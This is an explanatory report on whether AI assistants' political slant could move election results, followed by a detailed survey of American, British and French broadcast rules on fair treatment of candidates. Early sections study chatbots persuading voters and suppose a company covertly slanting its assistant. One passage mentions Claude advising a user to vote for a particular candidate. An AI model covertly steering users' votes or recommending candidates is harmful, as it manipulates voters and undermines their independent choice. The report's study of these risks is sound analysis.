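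People don't always vote the way they say they will. Ballots are secret, so researchers have to rely on what people tell them, and research on advertising suggests that votes are harder to change than candidates' ratings. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* cites a study in which campaign advertisements raised candidates' favorability by 0.049 points on a five-point scale but changed vote choice by only 0.7 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) did find that chatbots had sizable effects on political behavior, but people cast their ballots days or weeks later, after seeing many other messages.

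A slant could also affect whether people vote. In Luettgau and colleagues' survey of 2,499 British adults after the 2024 election, most people who had used chatbots for political information felt no influence on their voting intentions. Of those who did feel influenced, 79% felt encouraged to vote. In the Princeton audit, ChatGPT with memory on spoke a little more warmly about each user's own party. Such a slant is unlikely to convert anyone, but it might motivate supporters on both sides to vote.

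### Does trust make the effect larger?

In the same survey, 62% of those users considered chatbots politically neutral, which gives them less reason to discount what an answer emphasizes. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested this with 2,144 Americans who held a misconception about economic policy. ChatGPT tried to correct the misconception over three rounds of messages, and it was less persuasive when participants had first read that it was biased against their party. In Potter and colleagues' experiment, people who were more excited than concerned about AI moved 2.6 points toward Biden, while those who distrusted it moved 1 point.

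Trust may matter less than this suggests. Lin and colleagues' participants knew they were talking to an advocate and were still persuaded, and in *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken the effect. However, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) did find a protective effect, and warning banners reduced, but did not remove, the search engine manipulation effect. The content of a warning probably matters, because people told that a chatbot has a goal can still judge its facts on their merits, while people told that it is hostile to their party have a reason to doubt the facts themselves.

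A reputation for neutrality can also limit an assistant's effect on votes. An assistant that argued as hard as the chatbots in the Nature study would soon lose that reputation, so a company trying to hide a slant has to keep it mild, and mild arguments persuade fewer people. Users' trust would make each slanted sentence more persuasive, but the need to keep that trust would limit how many an answer could contain.

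### What one point would mean in an election

Suppose a million people vote in a race between Smith and Jones, 10% of them ask an assistant about it, and the answers cause a net 1% of those to switch from Smith to Jones. That moves 1,000 votes from Smith to Jones and changes the gap by 2,000, or 0.2 points:

change in margin = 2 × share of voters who ask × net share of them who switch

The result depends heavily on the inputs. The first three rows below use the 1-point effect, and the last assumes someone has told every assistant to campaign for Jones.

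| Scenario | Share who ask | Net switch to Jones | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every assistant leans toward Jones | 10% | 1% | 0.2 points |
| Same, but only people who want help choosing are affected | 3% | 1% | 0.06 points |
| 60% of askers use an assistant that leans toward Jones, 40% one that leans toward Smith | 10% | 0.2% | 0.04 points |
| Every assistant campaigns for Jones, and 10% of Smith's supporters switch | 10% | 5% | 1 point |

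A 0.2-point change would decide only very close races. A one-point change would decide more races, but it would require every major developer to run the same campaign without anyone stopping it.

No experiment has tested the most important assumption, that an ordinary assistant's slant moves votes for a candidate as much as covert argument moved opinions on an economic policy. Velez and colleagues built their chatbot to argue against each user's view. A commercial assistant that leans slightly left or adapts to its user persuades less forcefully, and it pushes many users toward a candidate they already prefer.

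The calculation also assumes that the shift lasts until election day. If only a third of it did, as in the American experiment, the 0.2 points would shrink to about 0.07. Repeated questions during a campaign might rebuild the effect, but for a mild, covert slant, the 1-point estimate already includes eight weeks of answers.

Some errors could instead make the estimates too low. People who ask an assistant about an election may know less about it than other voters, and Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that less informed people were the easiest to persuade. Voters also know far less about candidates for city council or a state legislature than about Harris and Trump, so they would have fewer existing opinions to weigh against a slanted answer. But less informed people may be less likely to vote.

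An assistant's effect on votes also depends on what voters would have done instead of asking it. If a voter would otherwise have read search results with the same lean, the assistant has changed nothing. Luettgau and colleagues' results suggest this sometimes happens, so an estimate that compares slanted answers with no information would be too high.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the large effects in experiments have not translated into real-world influence. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also expects this translation to be difficult. This is a good reason to doubt effects of 10 or 20 points, which would be hard to miss, but it gives little reason to doubt effects of 1 point. To reliably detect a 1-point difference in vote choice between two equal groups, researchers would need about 39,000 people in each,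 or somewhat fewer if they knew how each person had originally planned to vote.

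## What do American broadcast rules require toward candidates?

Congress began regulating how radio stations treat candidates in 1927, long before anyone could measure how many votes a broadcast changed. The rule it passed that year is now Section 315 of the Communications Act. Lawyers call it the equal opportunities rule, though it is better known as equal time. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American radio and television stations, enforces it.

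### One appearance, step by step

On November 2, 2024, three days before the presidential election, the Democratic nominee, Kamala Harris, made a cameo on NBC's comedy show *Saturday Night Live*. Section 315 applied to it as follows:

1. Harris was a legally qualified candidate. The FCC (2026) uses this term for someone who has publicly announced a run and qualifies under the law to hold the office.
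2. She made a "use" of every station that carried the show. A candidate uses a station when her voice or image appears on it in a recognizable and positive way, even briefly. She doesn't have to ask for votes.
3. Each station had to record the free airtime in its online political file as soon as possible. It didn't have to notify her opponents.
4. Any other qualified candidate for president then had seven days to ask for an equal opportunity. With the election so close, a rival who wanted to reach voters had to ask much sooner.
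5. A station that received a request owed the rival comparable time and placement, which means a slot that could draw a similar audience. The slot had to be free because Harris had not paid for hers.
6. The station had no power to censor what the rival said.

NBC met its equal-time obligation by offering Donald Trump airtime. Brendan Carr, then an FCC commissioner and now the agency's chairman, had accused an NBC show of breaking the law. *Unequal Enforcement Of The Equal Time Rule* (Terry and Ugland, 2026) argues that his accusation was wrong.

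The stations would have owed nothing if no rival had asked. They didn't have to put Harris on the air either, since Section 315, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Candidates for public office* (2002), doesn't require stations to give any candidate time. However, a separate provision from 1971 lets the FCC revoke the license of a station that willfully or repeatedly denies federal candidates reasonable access to airtime, including the chance to buy it.

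The equal-time rule protects individual candidates, whatever their party. In the Los Angeles mayoral primary, a station that gave Karen Bass a free appearance would have owed the same to Nithya Raman, a fellow Democrat, as to Spencer Pratt, a Republican.

But the rule covers only the candidate's own appearance. An NBC host could have praised Harris for an entire monologue without NBC owing Trump any airtime, because the host was not a candidate. The FCC's *Law of Political Broadcasting* (1980), a primer for stations, includes the heading "Laws Apply Only to Appearances by Candidates." When an AI assistant describes Harris or advises someone to vote for her, its answer is like the host's monologue, not her cameo. Extending Section 315 to chatbots word for word would therefore not affect their vote recommendations.

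The conduct the rule covers is easy to check because the political file shows who appeared and when, so no one has to rate tone or decide how much praise would be fair. Rival candidates have the strongest reason to read the file.

### The news exemptions

Applied strictly, the rule made ordinary news coverage of a campaign difficult. In 1959 a Chicago station showed Mayor Richard Daley, who was running for reelection, welcoming a foreign diplomat. Lar Daly, a fringe candidate who campaigned in an Uncle Sam costume, asked for equal time, and the FCC sided with him. Lyons (2026), in *Resurrecting the Equal Time Rule*, describes how this led Congress to exempt "bona fide" (genuine) news. A candidate's appearance no longer counts if it occurs in:

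- a newscast
- a news interview
- a news documentary in which the candidate's appearance is incidental to the subject
- on-the-spot coverage of a news event, such as a party convention

The FCC did not think debates fit any of these categories, so Congress had to suspend the rule in 1960 to let John F. Kennedy and Richard Nixon debate on television. According to *Equal Time Rule*, an encyclopedia entry from Middle Tennessee State University, the FCC began treating debates as news events 15 years later, provided that someone unrelated to the candidates sponsored them.

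Outside these exemptions, stations must treat every qualified candidate equally, however minor. That can lead a station to drop an appearance. During California's 2003 recall election, which had 135 candidates for governor, CBS's *Late Late Show* prepared a sketch that spoofed two of them, Arnold Schwarzenegger and the adult film actress Mary Carey. Lyons recounts that network lawyers pulled it ten minutes before showtime because they feared the other 133 would demand airtime.

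### Talk shows and the notice of January 2026

Whether a talk show counts as a news interview is a much harder question. The FCC considers whether the show is regularly scheduled, whether the broadcaster or an independent producer controls it, and whether the producers choose guests, content and format for their newsworthiness rather than to help or hurt a candidate. Its answers have changed over the decades:

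| Year | Program | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | *The Tonight Show* with Jack Paar, after an appearance by Kennedy | Not exempt |
| 1980 | *Donahue*, a daytime talk show | Not exempt |
| 1984 | *Donahue* | Exempt |
| 2002 | *The View*, ABC's daytime talk show | Exempt |
| 2003 | Howard Stern's radio show | Exempt |
| 2006 | *The Tonight Show* with Jay Leno, after an appearance by Schwarzenegger | Interviews exempt |

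On January 21, 2026, the FCC's Media Bureau said in a public notice that the 2006 ruling applied only to Leno's program and that television stations had read too much into it. The bureau wrote that it had seen no evidence that any late-night or daytime talk show then on television would qualify, and that a program "motivated by partisan purposes" would not. It encouraged programs that wanted certainty to ask for a formal ruling.

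The law firm Wiley pointed out in its 2026 alert to broadcasters, *FCC Equal Opportunities Rule May Apply to Talk Shows, Media Bureau Says*, that the FCC's Media Bureau did not explain how it would identify a partisan purpose. Outsiders can measure comparable airtime with a clock and audience figures, but a talk show's exemption from the equal opportunities rule now depends on why a producer booked a guest, which they can rarely establish.

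In February, during the midterm campaign, CBS's *The Late Show With Stephen Colbert* canceled an interview at the last minute with James Talarico, a Texas state representative running for the US Senate. News reports linked the decision to Carr's remarks, according to Skall (2026), in *The FCC and the “Equal Opportunities” Rule*. Talarico was still competing for the Democratic nomination. Before a primary, only candidates for the same party's nomination count as opponents, so only his Democratic rivals could have claimed comparable time.

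Talarico had also appeared on *The View*. The FCC asked KTRK-TV, ABC's station in Houston, whether it had put the appearance in its political file and whether the show was a genuine news interview program. In March it directed the station to petition for a ruling, according to another Wiley alert, *FCC Seeks Comment on Whether ABC’s The View Qualifies*. ABC filed the petition in May and argued that the FCC had settled the question in 2002. Noveck (2026), in the Associated Press article *ABC fights back against FCC regulators in dispute over 'The View'*, reported that more than 77,000 public comments followed and that ABC said an "undeniable majority" supported the show.

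*'The View' throttles back political candidate bookings following FCC inquiry* (Tani, 2026) reported in July that the show had been booking fewer candidates since February. NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026) reported that it stopped hosting them in the months before the fall elections. ABC's late-night host Jimmy Kimmel also interviewed Talarico, who went on to win the Senate seat in November, but ABC put the interview on YouTube, where Section 315 doesn't apply.

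In a separate dispute, the FCC opened an early review in April of the licenses of ABC's eight local stations. The government's lawyers argued that the review supported an investigation into discrimination (Jacobson, 2026, *FCC Pleads Again To Appeals Court To Toss ABC Lawsuit*). ABC and its owner, Disney, sued in August. On November 25 a federal judge, Loren AliKhan, issued a preliminary injunction blocking the review and found it likely that the FCC was punishing the network for its speech. "This is not a close case," she wrote (de Guzman, 2026, *‘Not a Close Case:’ Judge Strikes Down Trump Administration’s Targeting of ABC*). The injunction left the January notice in place.

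### Even-handed enforcement or political pressure?

Carr presents the notice as ordinary enforcement. He says networks had assumed for years that their talk shows were news even when they had partisan motives, and that the FCC reminded them of a duty Congress wrote. The Washington Examiner's *FCC warns late-night and daytime talk shows about political equal-time exemptions* cites a count that seems to support the complaint. The Media Research Center, a conservative watchdog group, counted 31 Democrats but not one Republican officeholder among the guests on late-night shows in the second half of 2025.

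Daniel Suhr, president of the Center for American Rights, a public-interest law firm, makes the legal case for the notice in *The FCC's Public Notice on "Bona Fide News"*. He argues that the exemptions would defeat the rule if any program could claim to be news. He also shows that the FCC took a narrow view of talk shows from 1960 to 1980 and a broad one only from 1984, so the notice returns to an older practice.

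Critics see the notice as part of a campaign against broadcasters that displease the president. Anna Gomez, the FCC's only Democratic commissioner, issued a statement the same day, *Gomez on Latest FCC Effort to Pressure Broadcasters and Chill Speech* (2026). She points out that the commissioners never voted on a new policy and calls the notice an escalation in an effort "to censor and control speech". Representatives Debbie Dingell and Doris Matsui wrote to Carr in April asking him to reverse the notice, warning that stations would avoid newsworthy interviews for fear of the FCC (Debbie Dingell's office, 2026).

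Suhr is right that the FCC's precedents conflict, and a narrower reading of the statute's exemption is defensible. But the bureau used those precedents selectively. Its notice, itself a staff document, played down the Leno ruling as a staff decision without mentioning that the full commission had exempted *Donahue* in 1984.

The Media Research Center's count is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it covers officeholders, while the rule covers legally qualified candidates, and it does not show how many Republicans turned down invitations. The search audits compared mentions with polls or news coverage, and the count needs a similar baseline before it can show favoritism.

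The FCC's treatment of radio is the best evidence in the documents that it chose its targets. Section 315 applies to both radio and television, but the notice addressed only television, whose talk shows tend to have liberal hosts, and not talk radio, where conservative hosts dominate. According to NewscastStudio's *FCC’s selective enforcement of equal time rule raises questions about political motivations* (2026), Carr said the FCC had not seen a precedent that radio stations were misreading. However, the 2003 Howard Stern ruling concerned a radio show.

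AliKhan's ruling is further evidence of pressure, though it concerned a different FCC action. The judge counted eleven calls by President Trump over two years to strip ABC of its licenses and concluded that Carr had taken the president's words as "marching orders". A regulator can read the law reasonably and still apply it to punish critics. Whatever the motive, voters saw fewer candidates on television, and a show that books none still complies with Section 315 because it treats them all alike.

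### Rules on what the station itself said

For much of the twentieth century, other FCC rules did cover a station's own speech.

| Rule | What triggered it | What the station owed | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness doctrine | Running a station | Coverage of controversial public issues that included opposing views | 1949–1987 |
| Personal attack rule | A broadcast attack on someone's honesty or character during discussion of a controversial issue | Notice to that person and a chance to reply | 1967–2000 |
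| Political editorial rule | A station endorsing or opposing a candidate | Notice to the disadvantaged candidates and a chance to reply | 1967–2000 |

A station could meet the fairness doctrine over its whole schedule, without giving equal time or balancing each program. It had wide discretion over which issues to cover and whom to invite. Because the doctrine concerned issues, a station could satisfy it on housing policy without giving every candidate's plan the same airtime.

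The political editorial rule is the closest American precedent for a duty concerning chatbots' recommendations. If a Los Angeles station had broadcast an editorial advising viewers to vote for Bass, as Claude advised Mia Taylor to do, it would have had 24 hours to notify every other qualified candidate in the race, send them a script or tape, and offer them a reasonable opportunity to respond on its air. If the editorial had only opposed Pratt, the station would have had to do this only for Pratt.

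The station could endorse any candidate, as long as the same audience could hear the rivals' reply. The rule did not cover an admiring tone in the newscast or a reporter's choice of sources. It worked because an editorial was a deliberate public statement that anyone could record. An assistant's recommendation goes to one person in private and may be different the next time, so rival candidates would seldom learn of it.

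Stations objected that such rules discouraged the coverage they were supposed to improve. A broadcaster that avoided controversy never had to find an opposing speaker or give away airtime. In the 1980s the FCC came to agree and dropped the fairness doctrine as both unconstitutional and bad policy. A federal appeals court upheld the decision on policy grounds without deciding whether the doctrine was constitutional.

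The two reply rules lasted until October 2000, when the federal appeals court in Washington ordered the FCC to repeal them after the agency had failed for years to justify keeping them. The Supreme Court upheld these rules in 1969 and has never held that any of them violated the First Amendment.

### Why the rules bound broadcasters and not newspapers

Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC (1969) began when a Pennsylvania radio station aired an attack on the journalist Fred Cook, who had written a book critical of the presidential candidate Barry Goldwater. Cook asked for free time to reply, and the station refused. The Supreme Court sided with the FCC and upheld both reply rules and the fairness doctrine.

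The Court's reasoning depended on spectrum scarcity. Stations on the same frequency interfere with each other, so the government can license only a few. The Court held that the government could therefore require those few to share their airtime, and that the rights of viewers and listeners came before those of broadcasters. It also said it would reconsider if the rules reduced coverage.

Five years later, in Miami Herald v. Tornillo (1974), the Court struck down a Florida law that gave candidates a right to reply in any newspaper that criticized them. Pat Tornillo, a candidate for the state legislature, had demanded space under the law after the Miami Herald published editorials against him. The Court held that the law interfered with editors' decisions about what to print. The law's defenders had argued that a few owners controlled the press and that hardly anyone could afford to start a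 competing paper. The Court considered this argument at length but decided that the economic scarcity of newspapers did not justify a right of reply, as the scarcity of broadcast frequencies had.

Red Lion is still binding, and while it is, Suhr's constitutional argument works. If the FCC could require stations to air opposing views, Congress can require them to give rival candidates comparable time. But the Court has not relied on the decision since 1984, when it struck down a ban on editorials by public stations in FCC v. League of Women Voters, according to TechFreedom (2026), an advocacy group that filed comments in support of ABC. TechFreedom argues that scarcity is obsolete, noting that Joe Rogan's podcast has 14.5 million followers and no equal time obligation, while Kimmel's show has the obligation and averages 2.38 million viewers. In May, the FCC (2026) asked for comments on whether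 the equal opportunities rule is constitutional.

An AI developer needs no license and takes up no frequency that a competitor could have used. The closest equivalent to spectrum scarcity is market concentration, since a few companies provide most of the assistants that voters use, but the Court rejected an argument based on concentration in Tornillo. It did uphold a requirement that cable operators carry local stations in Turner Broadcasting v. FCC in 1997. However, its 1994 ruling in the same case had stressed that a cable operator controlled the physical connection to each subscriber's television. ChatGPT has no similar control over its users, who can open Gemini or a search engine in another tab.

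### What Moody implies for chatbots

The Supreme Court's most relevant recent decision, Moody v. NetChoice (2024), concerned Florida and Texas laws that restricted how social media platforms moderate posts. Florida's law barred platforms from giving less prominence to posts by or about candidates. The majority wrote that a platform makes expressive choices when it selects and arranges other people's posts in its main feed, as a newspaper editor does. The majority also rejected any government interest in deciding "the right balance of private expression".

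The majority also said that even if the Miami Herald in Tornillo had offered a right of reply to every candidate but one, Florida could not have forced the paper to include the last one. If an assistant's answers have the same protection as a newspaper's pages, a developer that deliberately favored Smith over Jones would be exercising a constitutional right, and a law requiring equal treatment would probably fail.

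TechFreedom goes further and treats Moody as having struck down Florida's rule on candidates, but the Court set aside the judgments in both cases and sent them back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. It also left open how the First Amendment applies to feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behavior. Its remarks on balance strongly suggest how it would treat a neutrality law, but they don't settle the question for a technology it didn't consider.

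An AI assistant writes its own text, while a feed arranges what other people have written. This difference could strengthen or weaken the assistant's First Amendment protection. It could strengthen it because an answer about Bass looks more like a newspaper editorial than a ranked list of posts. It could weaken it because a person writes an editorial to express a view, whereas nobody at Anthropic decided that Taylor should vote for Bass. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised this problem in a separate opinion in Moody, asking whether owners who hand moderation to an AI tool have made an expressive choice.

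Developers can answer that they do make such choices when they select training data, write system prompts and train a model to decline certain requests. That argument is strongest for a deliberate policy, such as an instruction not to tell people how to vote, and weakest for what is probably the most common kind of favoritism, where an incumbent looks better because the model found more information about her. A developer would find it awkward to defend that favoritism as its own expression while telling the public that its assistant has no political bias.

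Lower courts have begun to consider whether a chatbot's output is speech. In Garcia v. Character Technologies, a Florida mother sued the company behind the Character.AI chatbot after her son's suicide. In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway declined at that early stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. If other courts took the same view, lawmakers could regulate a chatbot's answers more like a product, without needing a scarcity argument. However, Conway also allowed the company to invoke its users' First Amendment right to receive speech. A voter who wants an assistant's frank opinion of the candidates could have that right whether or not the developer is speaking. The parties settled before an appeals court could decide how the two positions fit together.

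## What do British and French broadcast rules require toward candidates?

British and French broadcasters are also responsible for what their hosts and commentators say, while the American equal opportunities rule covers only candidates' own appearances. Ofcom, the British regulator, judges after a program airs whether each side got due weight. Arcom, the French regulator, counts politicians' speaking time. Since a 2024 court ruling, it has also had to assess the views of everyone else on air.

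### What "due" impartiality means in Britain

The Communications Act 2003 requires broadcasters to preserve due impartiality on political controversies and current public policy, and leaves the details to Ofcom's Broadcasting Code. Ofcom defines impartiality as not favoring one side over another, and "due" as adequate or appropriate to the subject and nature of the program. A broadcaster therefore doesn't have to divide time equally or air every argument. The balance required also depends on the type of channel, what its audience expects and how clearly the broadcaster signals the content in advance.

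The company that runs a channel may not use it to air its own opinions on these matters. Hosts of discussion programs may give their own opinions as long as other viewpoints get adequate room, but news presenters may not.

A broadcaster can balance its coverage of ordinary controversies over a series of linked programs on related issues, aimed at a similar audience. On major matters, which include elections, it must give due weight to a wide range of significant views in each program or in "clearly linked and timely" ones. In 2019, the Conservative Party complained about a climate debate on Channel 4. Ofcom (2019) rejected the complaint because the debate and a later news program, taken together, had adequately represented the party's view.

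Extra rules apply during the election period, which for a general election runs from the dissolution of Parliament until the polls close. Under Ofcom's *Section six* (2024), the part of the Code on elections:

- Broadcasters must give due weight to parties and independent candidates, taking into account their past support, their current support or both.
- If a candidate takes part in an item about her own constituency, the broadcaster must offer a place to every candidate whose party has significant past or current support there. A candidate who refuses can't block the item.
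- Any report on a constituency after nominations close must list all the candidates.
- Candidates may not present programs.

In 2017, Ofcom scrapped its list of larger parties and left broadcasters to decide how much weight to give each party, according to its *Due impartiality and elections statement*. Ofcom's *Guidance Notes* (2017) give votes more weight than polls, because votes measure choices people made. Broadcasters should look back over at least two comparable elections. They may discount a poll that stands alone, that differs sharply from others, or in which a party's support barely exceeds the margin of error.

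### The Makerfield complaint

On June 4, 2026, two weeks before a parliamentary by-election in Makerfield, in northwest England, the BBC's debate show *Question Time* invited five of the 14 candidates onto its panel. They represented Labour, Reform UK, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Greens. Rebecca Shepherd of Restore Britain, a party that had registered less than three months earlier, was not among them. The only poll of the constituency put Shepherd third with 7%, ahead of the Liberal Democrats (4%), the Greens (3%) and the Conservatives (2%). Ofcom's *Decision of the Election Committee on a complaint* (2026) describes what followed:

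1. Restore Britain complained to Ofcom before the show aired. Ofcom replied that it could act only after a broadcast, and that complaints about the BBC must normally go to the BBC first.
2. The BBC defended its choice, and on June 9 the party took its complaint back to Ofcom.
3. Ofcom sent the case to its Election Committee, which handles complaints that might require a remedy before polling day.
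4. On June 12, six days before the vote, the committee rejected the complaint.

The party argued that the poll was the only direct evidence of how people meant to vote in this contest, because the party did not exist at the last general election. The BBC answered that the pollster had reached 504 adults, of whom only 358 were likely to vote and named a party. Seven percent of 358 is about 25 people. Apart from polls the party had commissioned itself, most national polls that listed it put it at 3% to 4%. It had not run in the local council elections a month earlier.

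The committee accepted the BBC's reasoning. It asked only whether the BBC had made a reasonable decision on the evidence available that day, not whether the committee itself would have picked the same panel.

The poll gave only a rough estimate of Restore Britain's support, since 7% of 358 people has a margin of error of about 2.6 points either way. It was better evidence of the order of the parties. Restore Britain's lead over the Conservatives, roughly 25 people to seven, was probably not due to chance, though its lead over the Liberal Democrats, who had about 14, could have been.

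Shepherd came third with 3,111 votes, or 6.8%, according to UK Parliament's *By-election for the constituency of Makerfield on 18 June 2026*. The Conservatives, Greens and Liberal Democrats got 1,468 votes between them. Ofcom could not have known this, but the result shows how a baseline that relies on past votes can disadvantage a new party. Such a party needs stronger polling evidence, and few pollsters survey a single constituency.

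The committee told broadcasters to keep new evidence of support under review. On June 8, after a second poll had come out, a BBC by-election debate again left Shepherd off the panel and showed a clip of her instead. The Code's rule on offering places to constituency candidates fits the complaint most closely, but it doesn't bind the BBC. The BBC follows its own code on this point, and its board oversees it.

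### How France counts speaking time

In ordinary times, French broadcasters give a third of politicians' speaking time to the president and government and divide the rest among the parties according to their political weight. Arcom checks the totals every three months. This summary comes from a user's note on X that cites Arcom's website and is preserved as Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2024). If politicians speak on a channel for 600 minutes in a quarter, the president and government should get about 200, and a party with 15% of the political weight should get about 60 of the remaining 400.

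In France, the airtime rule changes in two stages during a presidential election. In the first, candidates get equitable time. Arcom told a committee of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, that it judges equity mainly from the previous election's results, but also from elections held since, polls and how actively each candidate is campaigning. In the second, the official campaign in the 15 days before the vote, every candidate gets the same amount of time. Unlike American stations, French stations must provide this time even if no rival asks for it.

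Suppose four candidates and their supporters speak on a channel for 200 minutes in each stage, and the evidence points to weights of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%.

| Candidate | Equitable target | Minutes aired | Gap | Target in the official campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 92 | +12 | 50 |
| B | 60 | 58 | −2 | 50 |
| C | 40 | 42 | +2 | 50 |
| D | 20 | 8 | −12 | 50 |

The channel has given D less than half the time D was due. Arcom doesn't publish a formula for the weights, so the channel could argue that D deserved 5% rather than 10%, which would cut D's shortfall from 12 minutes to 2. In the official campaign, the channel can't dispute D's share, and D's entitlement rises from 20 minutes to 50.

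In 2017 the Front National, now the National Rally, said it had received too little airtime and wanted to make up the difference in the next counting period. The predecessor of Arcom, France's broadcasting regulator, refused because the rules don't allow this, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

French broadcasters count candidates' time themselves. For the 2024 parliamentary elections, Arcom (2024) required national broadcasters to submit their totals, which it published online, and required all broadcasters to keep recordings that it could check. In a presidential campaign, broadcasters keep two totals. Speaking time covers what candidates and their supporters say, and airtime also includes time when a channel shows candidates on camera or its journalists talk about them (Euronews, 2017).

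Candidates can get equal total airtime and still be treated unequally if one candidate's time airs mostly overnight. If the channel gave D the full 50 minutes in the official campaign but aired 35 of them between midnight and 6 a.m., D would have only 15 of the 165 daytime minutes, or 9%. In a similar case, Electron Libre reported that on June 11, 2026, Arcom ordered the public broadcaster Radio France to comply with the rules after finding that nearly 60% of the National Rally's time on France Inter, and more than 70% on France Info, had aired between midnight and 5:59 a.m.

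### The CNews ruling

CNews is a 24-hour news channel owned by the billionaire Vincent Bolloré, and critics have compared it to Fox News. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders complained to Arcom that the channel's debates aired too narrow a range of views. Arcom declined to act because it believed the law required it to consider only politicians' airtime, and the complaint didn't show a breach of the airtime rules.

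On February 13, 2024, the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled that Arcom had read the law too narrowly. To assess a channel's pluralism, meaning the diversity of opinion it airs, Arcom has to consider everyone who speaks, including hosts, commentators and guests. The court gave Arcom six months to reexamine CNews and did not decide whether the channel had broken the rules.

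In July 2024, Arcom adopted a new test under which a channel breaches its duty if its output shows a "manifest and lasting imbalance" in the opinions expressed. For rolling news channels, Arcom judges this over at least a month. A week after adopting the test, it warned CNews about its May 2021 coverage.

Four organizations then asked Arcom to apply the new duty as a quota, requiring 14 channels and stations to give each current of opinion time in proportion to its weight in French society. The court refused in July 2025 because Arcom would have had to decide which camp each speaker belonged to, as the Conseil d'État's *Pluralism in television and radio* explains. Arcom must therefore judge the overall diversity of opinion without labeling speakers.

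Reporters Without Borders complained about CNews again in January 2026, this time about March 2025. According to Arcom's *Decision of 12 June 2026 issuing a formal notice* (2026), the regulator's staff reviewed 168 hours of the channel's most-watched programs, divided them into topics, and noted which views people expressed and whether anyone contradicted them. On each of the five main themes, including security, the war in Ukraine and the left-wing party La France Insoumise, the speakers largely agreed in more than three-quarters of the segments. Hosts often opened with an editorial that set the line for the debate, and some cut short panelists who disagreed.

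CNews responded with its own automated tally, which had found more than 550 distinct ideas or opinions in one month of its Ukraine coverage. Arcom replied that the channel hadn't substantiated the figure, and that occasional dissent didn't show that other views got enough room to balance the dominant one. It ordered the channel to comply, which left CNews one step from disciplinary action, according to Rose's (2026) *French watchdog orders conservative news channel CNews to comply with pluralism rules*.

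### What each method misses

| | Ofcom's judgment | French speaking-time count |
|---|---|---|
| What the regulator examines | A program and those linked to it | Politicians' minutes over a period |
| When | After broadcast | Throughout the campaign |
| Tone and hosts' remarks | Considered | Ignored |
| Small and new parties | Depends on their votes and polls | Same, until the official campaign makes time equal |
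| Could someone else repeat the result? | Not reliably | Yes, with the recordings and a stopwatch |

Arcom has assessed CNews both by counting politicians' speaking time and by judging what everyone on the channel said. The count for the first quarter of 2025 showed no significant breach, but a later review of March, part of that quarter, found a manifest and lasting imbalance. A channel can give politicians of every party their fair share of time and fill the rest of its airtime with commentators who agree with one another.

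The count does not measure tone, even when politicians are speaking. Ten minutes of friendly questions count the same as ten minutes of hostile ones. National Rally deputies complain in a bill before the Assemblée nationale that broadcasters can fill a party's quota with old clips, and that short fragments are treated the same as live interviews.

A judgment can take all of this into account, but it is harder to check. In its decision, Arcom explains what it means for views to converge, but gives no evidence that two reviewers working separately would have sorted the segments the same way. Auditors of AI assistants routinely test whether their judges agree. Such a test would make Arcom's figure of more than three-quarters much more convincing, especially since the court has barred the regulator from using the speakers' politics as a cross-check.

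Ofcom's method can also miss small omissions that add up, because it examines particular programs. If ten broadcasters each leave the same new party off a single panel, every decision could be defensible while the party gets almost no exposure. A running count across broadcasters would show the total.

### Criticisms and replies

The usual objection to equal time is that it creates false balance. In 2017, France's strict rule gave 11 presidential candidates the same airtime, so Jacques Cheminade, who was polling below 5%, got as much as Marine Le Pen and Emmanuel Macron. To reduce this problem, France limits strict equality to the last two weeks of the campaign. Ofcom never requires equality, and wrote in a letter to the Daily Telegraph that due impartiality isn't "a mathematical construct" in which each opposing view gets equal airtime.

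Weighing parties by past votes reduces false balance but protects established parties, as Restore Britain found. France at least lets small parties catch up before the vote, although the equitable stage may have shaped the polls by then.

Critics of the regulators' discretion come from opposite directions. In Britain, many think Ofcom is too lenient with GB News, a channel that hires politicians as hosts. Chris Banatvala, who drafted Ofcom's first broadcasting code, asked in The New World, a British weekly, whether public broadcasters now face stricter standards than everyone else. According to Press Gazette, Ofcom replied that it applies its standards equally and has acted against GB News. In October 2024 it fined the channel £100,000 for giving Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, a "mostly uncontested platform" before a general election. Ofcom said it would not enforce the fine until GB News's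 court challenge ended.

The courts have also limited Ofcom. In 2025 a High Court judge quashed two of its decisions against GB News over a show hosted by Jacob Rees-Mogg, then a sitting MP (Wilkins (2025), *High Court overturns Ofcom’s decisions on breach of due impartiality rules*). Ofcom withdrew three more decisions and proposed a new rule on politicians as presenters. It dropped the proposal that October after broadcasters warned of a "de facto ban", and issued guidance instead (Tobitt (2025), *Ofcom backs away from change to rule over politicians acting as presenters*). Ofcom may revisit the issue, since Ian Cheshire, the government's choice to chair it, promised "serious conversations" in May 2026 about whether sitting politicians should host current affairs programs (Olsson (2026), *Government’s choice for Ofcom chair raises concerns over GB News impartiality*).

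French critics mostly think Arcom now goes too far. The complaint in *Pluralism of Opinions* (Szczepanski, 2026) is that the regulator has moved from timing politicians, a fairly objective task, to evaluating ideas. Supporters of CNews add that the channel makes French media more diverse, because left-leaning outlets have long dominated (Brussels Signal, 2026). Arcom replies that a channel may have an editorial line, choose its topics and air any opinion, and that no single program has to be balanced. It objects only when one school of thought clearly dominates the channel's whole output.

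That reply doesn't specify how much dissent would be enough. A deputy in the Assemblée nationale raised this problem after the CNews notice, asking about legal certainty for broadcasters. Arcom promised closer monitoring of all the news channels from September 2026, so the channels will probably learn the threshold case by case.

### From channels to online creators

Both regulators are extending their rules online. In July 2026, Ofcom (2026) proposed the first enforceable standards for the BBC's websites, apps and social media accounts.

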